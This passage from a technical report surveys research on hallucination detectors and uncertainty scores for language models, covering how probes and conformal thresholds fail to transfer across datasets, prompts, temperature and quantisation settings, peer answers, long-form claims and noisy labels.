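When all of the bell-curve detector's scores fell by one standard deviation, its recall dropped but its AUROC stayed the same. An operator who labels some new answers can lower the threshold by the same amount and restore the original recall and FPR. Suppose instead that the two curves move closer together until the AUROC is 0.60. The operator can still reach 90% recall, but only by flagging 82% of the correct answers.

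Both failures appear in the experiments of Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, on one dataset at a time and tested them on others. They report AUROC and also accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. These are some of the results for Mistral-7B, an open model:

| Training data | Test data | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 |
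|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (reading comprehension) | RACE | 0.79 | 72% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | RACE | 0.73 | 59% |
| RACE | MMLU | 0.73 | 67% |
| Winogrande (commonsense) | Winogrande | 0.85 | 74% |
| TriviaQA | Winogrande | 0.58 | 50% |

The second and third rows have the same AUROC, but their accuracy differs by almost nine points, probably because 0.5 is a poor threshold for the MMLU probe on RACE. If half the answers are wrong and the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would raise that probe's accuracy on RACE from 59% to about 67%. In the last row, the best threshold would raise accuracy to only about 56%, because the probe has lost most of its ability to rank answers.

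To find out which failure has occurred, an operator has to label answers from the new data as right or wrong and compute the AUROC. With 50 of each, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.06. That sample is enough to tell an AUROC of 0.79 from 0.50, but not from 0.73.

### Probes from seven datasets

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple tested how well the simplest kind of probe works on datasets it wasn't trained on. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They trained one probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. Three datasets contain mostly factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), two contain maths problems, one contains biology questions and one contains questions about Wikipedia passages. The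 main results are for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and two other small models gave similar results.

Probes transferred well among the three factual datasets. The biology and maths probes did not transfer well to other subjects, and AUROC dropped substantially for most pairs of datasets.

To find the reason, Azizian and colleagues compared the weights of probes trained on different datasets. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets. They also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, and these ranked answers about as well as the full probes. The sparse probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of the activations they used, while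 most pairs shared less than 15%.

"Orthogonal" overstates the difference between the probes. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.4 would indicate a lot in common. The small overlap between sparse probes may also exaggerate the difference. When several activations carry the same information, sparse training tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily, so two probes can pick up the same signal from different activations. The cosine explains only about a third of the variation in how much AUROC the probes lose.

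The attempts to repair the transfer are more convincing:

- A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself.
- The best weighted combination of the six other probes also fell short, although Azizian and colleagues used labels from the seventh dataset to choose the weights.
- A larger network with 16 specialised probes did no better than a single linear one, even with settings tuned on the test dataset.
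- A single probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the specialised probes.

So one probe can serve several tasks, but it needs labelled answers from each of them.

Earlier results had been more encouraging. Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA carried over between topics, but all the statements used had much the same form. Azizian and colleagues cite a replication by Levinstein and Herrmann in which adding negations to the statements lowered accuracy by roughly 20%.

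Cautious thresholds can limit the number of missed errors on an unseen task, but they also flag many correct answers. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets and aimed to miss at most 30% of wrong answers on the seventh. Their paper treats correct answers as the positive class, so its "false positives" are what this report calls missed hallucinations.

| Threshold | Wrong answers missed, mean | Wrong answers missed, 80th percentile | Correct answers flagged, mean |
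|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 48% |
| Split conformal | 25% | 47% | 44% |
| Conformal variant for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 76% |

The split conformal threshold met the target on average, but in the worst fifth of the tests it missed about half or more of the wrong answers. The multi-task variant was much safer, but it flagged three quarters of the correct answers.

### Detectors that recognise the task

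Some detectors seem to rank answers well only because they detect which kind of task an answer belongs to. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this on RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled answers that models wrote from supplied text or data. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data.

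One study examined ReDeEP, a leading detector that combines how much the model attends to the supplied text with how strongly its stored knowledge changes the output. On answers from Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.73 across all tasks together, but only 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for business descriptions when each task was measured separately.

The overall figure can exceed all three because hallucinations are much more common in one task. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the test set has 150 answers per task, of which 123 business descriptions, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries contain hallucinations. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 123 of 226 hallucinations (54%) and flags 27 of 224 correct answers (12%), so by the formula for yes-or-no scores its AUROC is

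$$\frac{1 + 0.54 - 0.12}{2} = 0.71$$

SAPLMA scores 0.70, no better than this rule. A simple probe on the activations also identified without error which prompts contained structured data.

Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors tuned or trained on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUROC was 0.55 for SAPLMA, 0.52 for ReDeEP, 0.51 for logistic regression, 0.50 for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and 0.48 for a classifier that uses a sparse autoencoder (which re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features). The researchers conclude that none of these methods generalises.

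For three of the five, however, the results don't show whether the ranking or the threshold failed. The sparse-autoencoder classifier's AUROCs match the yes-or-no formula exactly. On RAGTruth questions, for example, it flagged 41 of 52 hallucinations and 36 of 98 correct answers, which gives the reported 0.7106. The AUROCs for logistic regression and the random forest almost always match the formula too. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore seem to have computed these AUROCs from verdicts at a single threshold instead of the full range of scores. A detector that flags every answer gets 0.50 by this method, however well its scores rank the answers.

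This happened in their tests between RAGTruth tasks. The sparse-autoencoder classifier flagged all 150 answers in five of six transfers, and all but one in the sixth. Some of these detectors might have worked with a better threshold.

The AUROCs of ReDeEP and SAPLMA, 0.52 and 0.55, don't fit the yes-or-no formula, so they are better evidence that the ranking failed. But SAPLMA's AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.58 even when its training and test answers came from the same RAGTruth task, so it had little room to fall.

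### Attempts to make probes transfer

Ha and Vo tried adding features that should mean much the same on any dataset. They combined the 4,096 activations with four or five numbers derived from token probabilities, such as the average and maximum entropy over the answer's tokens. They tested Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on six datasets, and the AUROC rose in 32 of 36 transfers.

| Training → test data (Llama-2-7B) | Activations only | With token-probability features | Activations only, trained on the test dataset |
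|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → TriviaQA | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA → SQuAD | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA → Winogrande | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD → Winogrande | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The added features closed most of the gap in tests between the two datasets of factual and reading questions, but barely helped on commonsense questions. All four decreases involved Llama-2 and SWAG, a multiple-choice commonsense test. On SWAG, the random forest gave the new features less weight than some of the activations, so they could do little to correct its predictions.

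Ha and Vo always combined the new features with activations, so their comparison doesn't show how well token probabilities alone would have done. If token probabilities did as well as the combination, there would be no reason to train a probe for unfamiliar questions.

Training on more datasets doesn't reliably help either. A Llama-2 probe trained on both SQuAD and Winogrande had an AUROC of 0.66 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.67 for one trained on SQuAD alone. In a 2025 master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß trained probes on two benchmarks in succession. This only sometimes reduced the loss on other benchmarks.

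Badu (August 2026) reports a much more optimistic result in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*. The method measures how a model's activations change from one layer to the next, and a small trained network turns these changes into a risk score. With Llama-3-8B, the score's AUROC was 75.5 (out of 100) on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Badu writes that PoP loses less than 3.5 points when the model or the dataset changes.

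| Model | Dataset | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | FaithDial (dialogue based on supplied text) | 72.1 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 73.8 | −1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 72.4 | −3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | HaluEval (questions and dialogue) | 71.2 | −4.3 |

The last row contradicts the claim, though only slightly. A bigger problem is that the Qwen test can't be a pure transfer. The input size of PoP's network depends on the number of layers and the number of activations in each, and Qwen2.5-7B has fewer of both than Llama-3-8B. Badu must have adapted or retrained at least part of the network for Qwen, so it's unclear what the paper means by calling these results "zero-shot".

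The paper reports no confidence intervals. Its TruthfulQA test split has about 123 questions. With one answer per question, the AUROC would have a standard error of at least 4 points, which is as large as most of the changes in the table.

Badu also tested PoP on different shifts from those used for the other probes. Azizian and colleagues moved probes between factual questions and maths, and Ha and Vo moved them from trivia to commonsense reasoning. Badu either changed only the model or moved PoP to dialogue and general questions. PoP's small losses are therefore compatible with the other probes' large ones, and they don't show that PoP would lose little in a move from trivia to maths.

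### Scores without a trained probe

An untrained score can't learn the quirks of one dataset, so we might expect its ranking to hold up better. Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested twelve UE methods on Llama-2-7B, none of them a classifier trained on right and wrong answers. They treated CoQA, which has conversational questions about passages, and bAbIQA, which has one-word questions about simple stories, as familiar datasets. The unfamiliar dataset was ALCUNA, which has questions about artificial entities that can't have been in the model's training data.

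The metric was PRR, which is negative when a method tends to reject the better answers. The answers were graded by students, by two other language models (Gemma and Vicuna) and with two measures of text similarity. The choice of grading method mattered more than the choice of dataset.

| Method | CoQA, graded by people | ALCUNA, graded by people | ALCUNA, graded by Gemma | ALCUNA, graded by Vicuna |
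|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.17 | 0.71 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity | 0.16 | 0.66 | −0.10 | −0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| Eccentricity | 0.12 | 0.64 | −0.37 | −0.24 |
| P(True) | −0.03 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's activations lie from those for a set of reference texts.

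All twelve methods did better on ALCUNA, the unfamiliar dataset, than on CoQA when people judged the answers. But seven of them had a negative PRR on ALCUNA when Gemma was the judge, even though Wang and colleagues preferred Gemma because its grades agreed closely with the students'.

Refusals might explain the disagreement. The ALCUNA prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, and Wang and colleagues count that reply as the best possible answer. If a judge instead marks it wrong for not matching the reference, every confident "I don't know" counts as a confident error, and a good uncertainty score appears to rank answers backwards. The study doesn't test this explanation.

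Measured against human grades, P(True) and density-based methods, such as Mahalanobis distance, were among the four worst of the twelve methods on ALCUNA, although Wang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that these methods are better on unfamiliar data. They concede in the text that P(True) still can't be considered effective. Their results give some reason to think that untrained scores can rank answers to unfamiliar questions, but the evidence comes from one unfamiliar dataset and one model from 2023.

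*TruthTorchLM* reports a similar result for a change of task. The AUROC of semantic entropy was lower on maths than on trivia but still far from chance.

### Three domains with very different base rates

*HalluScan* set the thresholds it moved between domains using 600 answers from four models, each of which answered 50 questions per domain. The models have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table gives the F1 averaged over six methods, with base rates in brackets. The last row, calculated from the base rates, gives the F1 from flagging every answer.

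| Source of the threshold | Commonsense (2.5%) | Open-domain (74%) | Scientific (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Scientific | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The thresholds from the open-domain and scientific questions do about as well as flagging every answer, or worse, so their F1 mostly reflects the base rates. The F1 of 0.85 for scientific questions with their own threshold is hard to explain. A low enough threshold flags every answer, which would give an F1 of about 0.96 there, so a threshold chosen to maximise F1 should get close to that. The search for thresholds may have left out the lowest ones.

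As on RAGTruth, base rates distort the overall AUROCs. The best method, in which the model rates its own claims, had an AUROC of 0.69 on all 600 answers. Ranking the answers only by domain, with scientific questions as the riskiest and commonsense questions as the safest, would give an AUROC of 0.91.

*HalluScan* found that semantic entropy, a language model acting as judge, and a method that checks claims against retrieved documents all appeared to rank answers backwards, and it reversed their scores before reporting any results. It attributes the backwards ranking by semantic entropy to small models' tendency to repeat the same misconception when they are wrong but phrase correct answers in varied ways.

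Without the reversal, the AUROCs on all 600 answers are 0.47 for semantic entropy, 0.49 for the judge and 0.55 for the retrieval method. The retrieval method's AUROC is above 0.50, so the reversal made that method worse overall. All three values are within two standard errors of 0.50, so these scores may contain little information about errors in small models.

The direction also varied by domain. Before the reversal, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.30 on commonsense questions and 0.55 on scientific ones, so reversing it improves detection on commonsense questions but worsens it on scientific ones. But the 0.30 is based on only five hallucinations, and a score unrelated to hallucination would have an AUROC that low by chance about one time in 16.

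## When the prompt, the model settings or the answer length change

A threshold can fail even when users keep asking the same questions, because an uncertainty score also depends on the text before the question, the settings used to run the model, and the length of the answer. Density-ratio weights don't correct for these changes because they adjust only for a new mix of questions.

### Chat history, typos and instructions

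Bakman and colleagues changed their prompts in three ways that left the correct answers the same, then checked how well the 19 UE methods still ranked answers. They used Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini again, with 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K (the school maths problems), and averaged the PRR over five runs.

In one experiment, each new question followed three earlier questions and the model's answers, to imitate a conversation. The earlier questions came from either the same dataset or a different one, so a trivia question might follow three maths problems. Adding them did little or no harm to most methods. The attention score was the exception, perhaps because it depends on text length, but it had ranked answers barely better than chance even without them.

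Most methods also ranked answers about as well as before when the researchers added a typo to each question by replacing, swapping, deleting or inserting one character at random. Two typos per question made no real difference either.

An instruction to answer confidently did more damage, lowering PRR on both models. On GPT-4o-mini it hurt the methods based on token probabilities most. Methods that compare sampled answers were more robust than the other families. For GPT-4o-mini that finding is fairly convincing, because Bakman and colleagues tuned the instruction to degrade three methods as much as possible, and two of those compare sampled answers. The two models received different instructions, though, so the results don't show which model is more vulnerable. An operator could innocently write a milder instruction of this kind, for instance to make a customer-service bot sound less hesitant.

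All of these results measure how well the scores rank answers, not whether a fixed threshold still works. A prompt that improves the ranking could still make a threshold unreliable. On GPT-4o-mini's maths answers, a history of similar problems raised the PRR of probability-based methods, an effect Bakman and colleagues liken to learning from examples. If the model copies the format of the earlier answers, many of its tokens probably become more predictable, which would lower the log-probability uncertainty scores of both right and wrong answers. A threshold calibrated on opening questions might then miss errors later in the same conversation. Bakman and colleagues report no ARE for any of the prompt changes, so the effect on recall is unknown.

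### Temperature and quantisation

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) provides direct evidence on thresholds when serving settings change, although the evidence comes from multiple-choice and classification tasks. Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the models, questions and prompts the same and changed only the numerical precision and the temperature. They call any change in the score distribution caused by such settings "inference-time model shift".

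The study covered eight open models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model ran in 12 configurations, combining three levels of precision (16-bit, 8-bit and the 4-bit format nf4) with four temperatures (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0). For each question, the conformal method returns every answer option whose probability reaches a threshold, and this set should contain the correct option 90% of the time.

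Temperature affects these sets because it changes the probabilities themselves. A model gives each possible token *v* a raw score ℓ<sub>v</sub>, and at temperature *t* the token's probability is

$$p_t(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell_v/t)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(\ell_{v'}/t)}$$

Suppose a question has three one-token options with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, and the threshold is 0.25. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

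| Temperature | Option A | Option B (correct) | Option C | Options in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | A |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A, B |
| 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | A, B |

The order of the options never changes, but at 0.5 the correct one drops out of the set.

A change in temperature can also make a hallucination detector miss a wrong answer. If the model answers A, which is wrong, and the uncertainty score is one minus the answer's probability, the score is 0.40 at a temperature of 1 and 0.22 at 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 flags the answer at the higher temperature but misses it at the lower one. An operator can avoid this problem by always computing the score at the same temperature, whatever temperature the service uses to generate text. That works for token probabilities, but not for methods that compare sampled answers, because the samples vary less at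 a low temperature.

Doula and Mühlhäuser's main test ran the models in the 4-bit format at a temperature of 0.5 and tried thresholds from all 12 configurations. The table gives coverage averaged over the eight models. "Pooled" is a single threshold from calibration data for all 12 configurations combined, and the last column uses the most cautious of the 12 thresholds. Some averages are calculated from individual models' results.

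| Benchmark | Matching threshold | Other thresholds, mean | Other thresholds, worst | Pooled | Most cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 68.6% | 91.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% | 91.5% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| MobileActions (choosing an action on a phone) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 89.8% | 91.3% |

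Sampling error can't explain the drop on MMLU-Pro, since each threshold was set using 2,500 questions and each test used 8,000. The pooled threshold did badly because its guarantee covers only the average over the mix of configurations. That guarantee can hold even when the threshold is too strict for one configuration, if it is loose enough for the others.

The models were weak at MMLU-Pro, however. Even with the matching threshold, the sets contained 7.1 of about 9.5 options on average, so the 90.2% came from sets that ruled out few options. The tests also include drops in temperature from 2.0 to 0.5, a larger change than many operators would make. The 50.8% is therefore better read as a warning than as a forecast for a typical service.

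Changing the conformal score doesn't remove the problem. On CommonsenseQA, coverage with adaptive prediction sets fell from 98% to an average of about 89% when the thresholds were mismatched. The sets that reached 98% contained an average of 3.7 of the five options.

#### How much is due to quantisation?

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantisation are each enough to cause a mismatch, but their averages don't quite show this for quantisation. When they fixed the deployment temperature at 0.5 and varied the precision, they still took the thresholds for each configuration from all eleven others, nine of which had a different temperature.

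Other figures from the audit suggest that quantisation usually matters much less. On MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.5, the matching thresholds covered 90.6% on average over the three precision levels, and the most cautious of all 12 thresholds covered 91.8%. The thresholds for the three levels must therefore be fairly close together at that temperature. Some individual models are exceptions. With Qwen2.5-3B on DBpedia-14, for example, the worst threshold covered 76% at 4-bit precision, compared with an average of 83% over all three levels.

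#### Why the same change can raise or lower coverage

The size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. With the 4-bit format and a temperature of 0.5, mismatched thresholds on DBpedia-14 gave average coverage of 80% for one model and 95% for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that predicts the direction, but their set sizes suggest an explanation.

On MMLU-Pro, the models rank the correct option first much less than 90% of the time, so sets have to include lower-ranked options to reach the target. Lowering the temperature makes those options less probable and pushes some below the threshold, as in the three-option example.

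Qwen2.5-7B, on the other hand, chose the right category on DBpedia-14 more than 90% of the time. The conformal method brought coverage down to 90% by returning an empty set for some questions. At a low temperature, the most probable option often has a probability close to 1, so the threshold must be very high to produce these empty sets. Few options reach that threshold at a higher temperature. In the worst pairings, averaged over the four deployment temperatures, this model's coverage was 22% and its sets held 0.22 categories on average, so most were empty.

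If this explanation is right, an operator can guess from the model's accuracy which temperature change after calibration is risky. Lowering the temperature is risky when accuracy is below the coverage target, and raising it is risky when accuracy is above the target. For a detector that scores only the model's most probable answer, lowering the temperature is risky whatever the accuracy, because that answer then looks more certain and the detector misses more errors.

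### The maximum-threshold remedy

An operator who doesn't know which settings the service will use can prepare for the worst of them. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate a separate threshold for each configuration and then keep the most permissive. Conformal methods often use a nonconformity score, here one minus an option's probability, and keep every option whose score is at or below a threshold *q*. The remedy is to use

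$$q_{\max} = \max_{c}\, q_c$$

where *q<sub>c</sub>* is the threshold for configuration *c*. Raising the threshold can add options to a set but can't remove any. Since *q*<sub>max</sub> is at least as large as *q<sub>c</sub>*, the new set contains the old one, and coverage in configuration *c* is still at least 90%. This holds for every configuration in the calibration data, whatever mix of them the service uses. It says nothing about a configuration that nobody calibrated, such as a temperature of 0.2.

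In the main test, the remedy enlarged the sets only slightly, from an average of 7.1 to 7.5 options on MMLU-Pro, because low-temperature deployment was the case that needed a permissive threshold. The sets can grow much more when the service also runs at other temperatures. Averaged over the four temperatures in the 4-bit format, coverage on MMLU-Pro rose to 98%, but the sets contained 8.9 of about 9.5 options, so they excluded hardly any. On CommonsenseQA they grew from 2.0 to 3.8 of five options, and on DBpedia-14 from 1.6 to 4.4 of 14 categories.

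Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried guessing the current configuration from the model's output and guarding only against the plausible configurations. This produced even larger sets in the main test, about 8.6 options on MMLU-Pro, partly because the method has to reserve some of its permitted errors for wrong guesses.

By the same logic, a hallucination detector with a recall target would use the *lowest* threshold that any configuration requires. In the earlier bell-curve example, 90% recall requires a threshold of 0.72 before all the scores fall by 1 and −0.28 afterwards. Using −0.28 in both cases keeps recall at 90% or higher, but with the original settings the detector then flags 61% of correct answers instead of 24%.

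### Answers from other models

Some systems let several models discuss a question before settling on an answer. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated thresholds on models that answered alone, then showed the models messages from supposed peers. They used four open models and multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, with a coverage target of 90%.

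Discussion lowered the threshold's coverage, from 90% to 74%, only when all the peers gave the same wrong answer. Coverage rose to about 94% when the peers disagreed with one another or were all correct.

The loss of coverage varied widely between models. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage when the peers all gave wrong answers was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Confidence before the discussion did not predict the loss. Qwen and Gemma gave the correct option almost the same average probability when they answered alone, about 0.75, but the peers' messages lowered it by 0.75 for Qwen and by only 0.15 for Gemma. These averages probably cover somewhat different questions, since the drop can't exceed the starting value. The share of answers that a model changed under pressure predicted its loss of coverage better, so an operator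 could compare models by measuring that share.

Calibrating on answers the models gave under the same pressure brought coverage back to 90%. The sets grew from 2.4 to 3.1 out of four options for a predictor that averages the four models' probabilities. Calibrating this way works only if the operator knows when such pressure will occur.

The peers' messages were artificial, and real peers won't be unanimously wrong on every question. If they were unanimously wrong on 10% of questions, and coverage was 74% on those and 94% on the rest, overall coverage would be 92%, and an operator who monitored only the average would miss the drop. Unanimous errors probably occur mostly on hard questions, so real coverage on those questions could be lower than in the experiment.

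Hu and Su measured prediction sets rather than a hallucination detector, but the same mechanism should affect detectors too. When a model adopts its peers' wrong answer and gives it a high probability, an uncertainty score based on that probability falls even though the answer is wrong. Comparing samples may not help either, because the same peer messages precede every sample.

### Scoring the claims in a long answer

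For long answers to questions such as "Who was George Orwell?", Bakman and colleagues scored each claim separately, as Mohri and Hashimoto had done. GPT-4o-mini split the answers into claims in two passes, because the first pass often left two facts in one sentence. Every claim had to make sense on its own, with full names instead of pronouns.

Most UE methods expect a question and an answer, so the researchers had to decide what these should be for a claim. Take the claim "George Orwell was born in 1903". They tried three strategies:

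- **Direct scoring** keeps the original question, "Who was George Orwell?", and treats the claim as the answer.
- **Question generation** has the model write a question that the claim answers, such as "When was George Orwell born?", and scores the claim as the answer to that.
- **Question-and-answer generation** also writes the question, but then the model answers it afresh. If the new answer agrees with the claim, the UE method scores the new answer. If not, the claim gets a very high uncertainty score.

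Writing *x* for the original question, *c* for the claim, *x′* for the generated question and *y′* for the new answer, the third strategy is

$$S(x,c) = \begin{cases} U(x', y') & \text{if } y' \text{ agrees with } c \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One weakness of direct scoring is that sampled answers to "Who was George Orwell?" may describe his novels, his politics or his time in Spain, differences unrelated to his year of birth. Asking a specific question removes most of this variation. A fresh answer also has the advantage of coming from the model's own distribution, whereas GPT-4o-mini words the claim even when Llama wrote the original text.

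The test used 50 questions from FActScore-Bio, which asks for biographies, and 50 from LongFact-Objects, which covers 38 topics. GPT-4o-mini's answers contained 1,290 claims on FActScore-Bio and 1,049 on LongFact-Objects, and Llama's contained 1,764 and 1,780. The researchers labeled the claims with software that searches Google and has a language model judge whether the results support each one.

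Bakman and colleagues report PRR only in charts, which show the order of the strategies more clearly than the gaps between them. Question-and-answer generation did best overall and direct scoring did worst. Writing five questions per claim instead of one nearly always helped, and averaging the five scores generally worked better than taking the minimum or maximum. PRR was higher on the biographies than on LongFact-Objects, but noticeably lower on both than on short trivia answers.

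The generated questions may be part of the problem. The prompt for writing them includes the example "Did stock market speculation contribute to the Great Depression?", which reveals the claim and invites a yes. Another example asks for Abraham Lincoln's most significant contribution. That question has several reasonable answers, so a model's answers could differ without being wrong. Averaging over five questions would reduce the effect of a bad one. *IUQ* (2026), a newer method that also turns claims into questions, allows several questions per claim because the splitting step may leave more than one fact in a claim.

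Generating questions also takes a lot of compute. A GPT-4o-mini biography in this test had about 26 claims, so five questions per claim requires about 130 questions and 130 new answers. A method that draws five samples per question needs up to 650 more samples.

An approach that needs less computation now seems at least as good. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares question-based methods with claim-response entailment, which samples several more long answers and checks whether they support each claim. Entailment had the highest AUPRC for claims in every setting. With five samples, it takes six extra generations, five for the new answers and one to split the original answer, plus the entailment checks. Mohri and Hashimoto's best score was of the same kind. In most cases, question-based scoring also worked better on whole sentences than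 on single claims, although sentences are harder to classify overall. Very small claims may not make good questions.

### Why a short-answer threshold may not fit claims

Different scoring strategies can give the same claim very different scores. *SeSE* (2025) describes how discrete semantic entropy works on long answers. The model answers several questions about each claim, and the method adds the original claim to the new answers as another candidate, then averages the entropy over the questions. For example, if the model gives five new answers to one question about Orwell's birth, the method calculates the entropy for that question over six candidates.

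| New answers | Clusters, including the claim | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All five say 1905 | 5 and 1 | 0.45 |
| Three say 1903, two say 1905 | 4 and 2 | 0.64 |

A threshold of 0.5 would pass the claim contradicted by all five answers and flag the one supported by most of them. Under question-and-answer generation, a new answer of 1905 would raise the claim's score above any threshold. A threshold chosen for one strategy therefore doesn't show where to set the threshold for the other, even if both use semantic entropy.

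A single disagreement, scored as infinite, would make the average over five questions infinite, so the software presumably uses a large finite number instead. If that number is 10 and ordinary scores lie between 0 and 1, each disagreement adds 2 to the average. The averages then form separate groups according to how many of the five answers disagreed, and recall jumps whenever the threshold crosses a group.

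A threshold that works well for short answers can flag too many long ones, even if the scores don't shift. An FPR of 10% might be acceptable for trivia, but if false alarms are independent, a detector with that rate would flag at least one claim in 94% of biographies that contain 26 claims, all true (1 − 0.9<sup>26</sup>). With 90% recall, and if misses are independent too, it would catch all the errors in an answer with three false claims only 73% of the time. False alarms within one answer probably tend to occur together, which would lower the 94% figure, but an operator who withholds any answer with a flagged claim still needs a much lower FPR than a trivia service does.

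Calibrating on claims is the natural solution, but the number of labelled claims overstates the sample size. If 20% of the 1,290 biography claims were false, the calibration set would contain 258 errors from only 50 answers. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get a dozen claims wrong at once, so these errors provide less information than 258 errors on separate questions would. Mohri and Hashimoto's method avoids this overcounting by computing one safe threshold per answer, so 50 answers count as only 50 examples.

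Bakman and colleagues measured how well the scores rank claims, but not whether thresholds transfer. It is still unknown how far recall would miss its target if a threshold set on trivia answers were applied to biography claims. The labels would complicate such a test, because a claim counts as wrong when the search finds no support for it, so a true but obscure fact can be labeled wrong.

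## What audits show about the labels, the benchmarks and the scores

Mistakes in the labels that mark answers right or wrong distort the AUROC that an operator uses to choose a detector, and they also change the threshold. Recent audits have checked the labels, the benchmark texts and the scores.

### How wrong labels move a threshold

Take the bell-curve detector again, with mean scores of 0 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones, and a threshold of 0.72 for 90% recall. Suppose the judge recognises every wrong answer but also rejects 10% of the correct ones at random. In a calibration set of 1,000 answers with 200 real errors, the judge reports 280 errors, of which 80 are correct answers. Write *c* for the share of mistakes among the "wrong" labels, here 80/280, or 29%. For 90% recall on the labelled data, the operator needs the threshold *t* that solves

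$$(1-c)\,\Phi(t-2) + c\,\Phi(t) = 0.10$$

The 80 correct answers mostly score low, so the threshold has to fall to −0.44 to flag enough of them. Recall on real hallucinations is then 99%, but the detector flags 67% of correct answers instead of 24%.

The measured AUROC also falls, to (1 − *c*) × 0.92 + *c* × 0.5, because a mislabelled correct answer outranks another correct answer only half the time.

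| Real base rate | Mistakes among "wrong" labels | Threshold | Real recall | Real FPR | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with perfect labels | 0% | 0.72 | 90% | 24% | 0.92 |
| 40% | 13% | 0.14 | 97% | 44% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 29% | −0.44 | 99% | 67% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 66% | −1.03 | over 99% | 85% | 0.65 |

The same judge causes the most error when the model is accurate, because correct answers then far outnumber wrong ones. The operator sees 90% recall on the labelled data in every row.

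If the judge instead accepts 10% of wrong answers at random, the ones it still rejects are representative of all wrong answers, so the threshold stays at 0.72. The measured AUROC falls to 0.90 at a base rate of 40%. A lenient judge is therefore safer than a strict one for a recall target, as long as its mistakes are random.

Real judges' mistakes usually follow a pattern. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a benchmark with three sets of deliberately noisy labels, in which the errors depend on the example. They found that label noise made detectors worse. But label errors can also make a detector look better than it is if the detector makes related mistakes.

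### Word overlap and answer length

Many evaluations label answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that the sequence makes up into an F1 score. Evaluations commonly count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3.

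Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, show how this goes wrong. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813". For a one-word reference and an answer of *L* words that contains it,

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{L+1}$$

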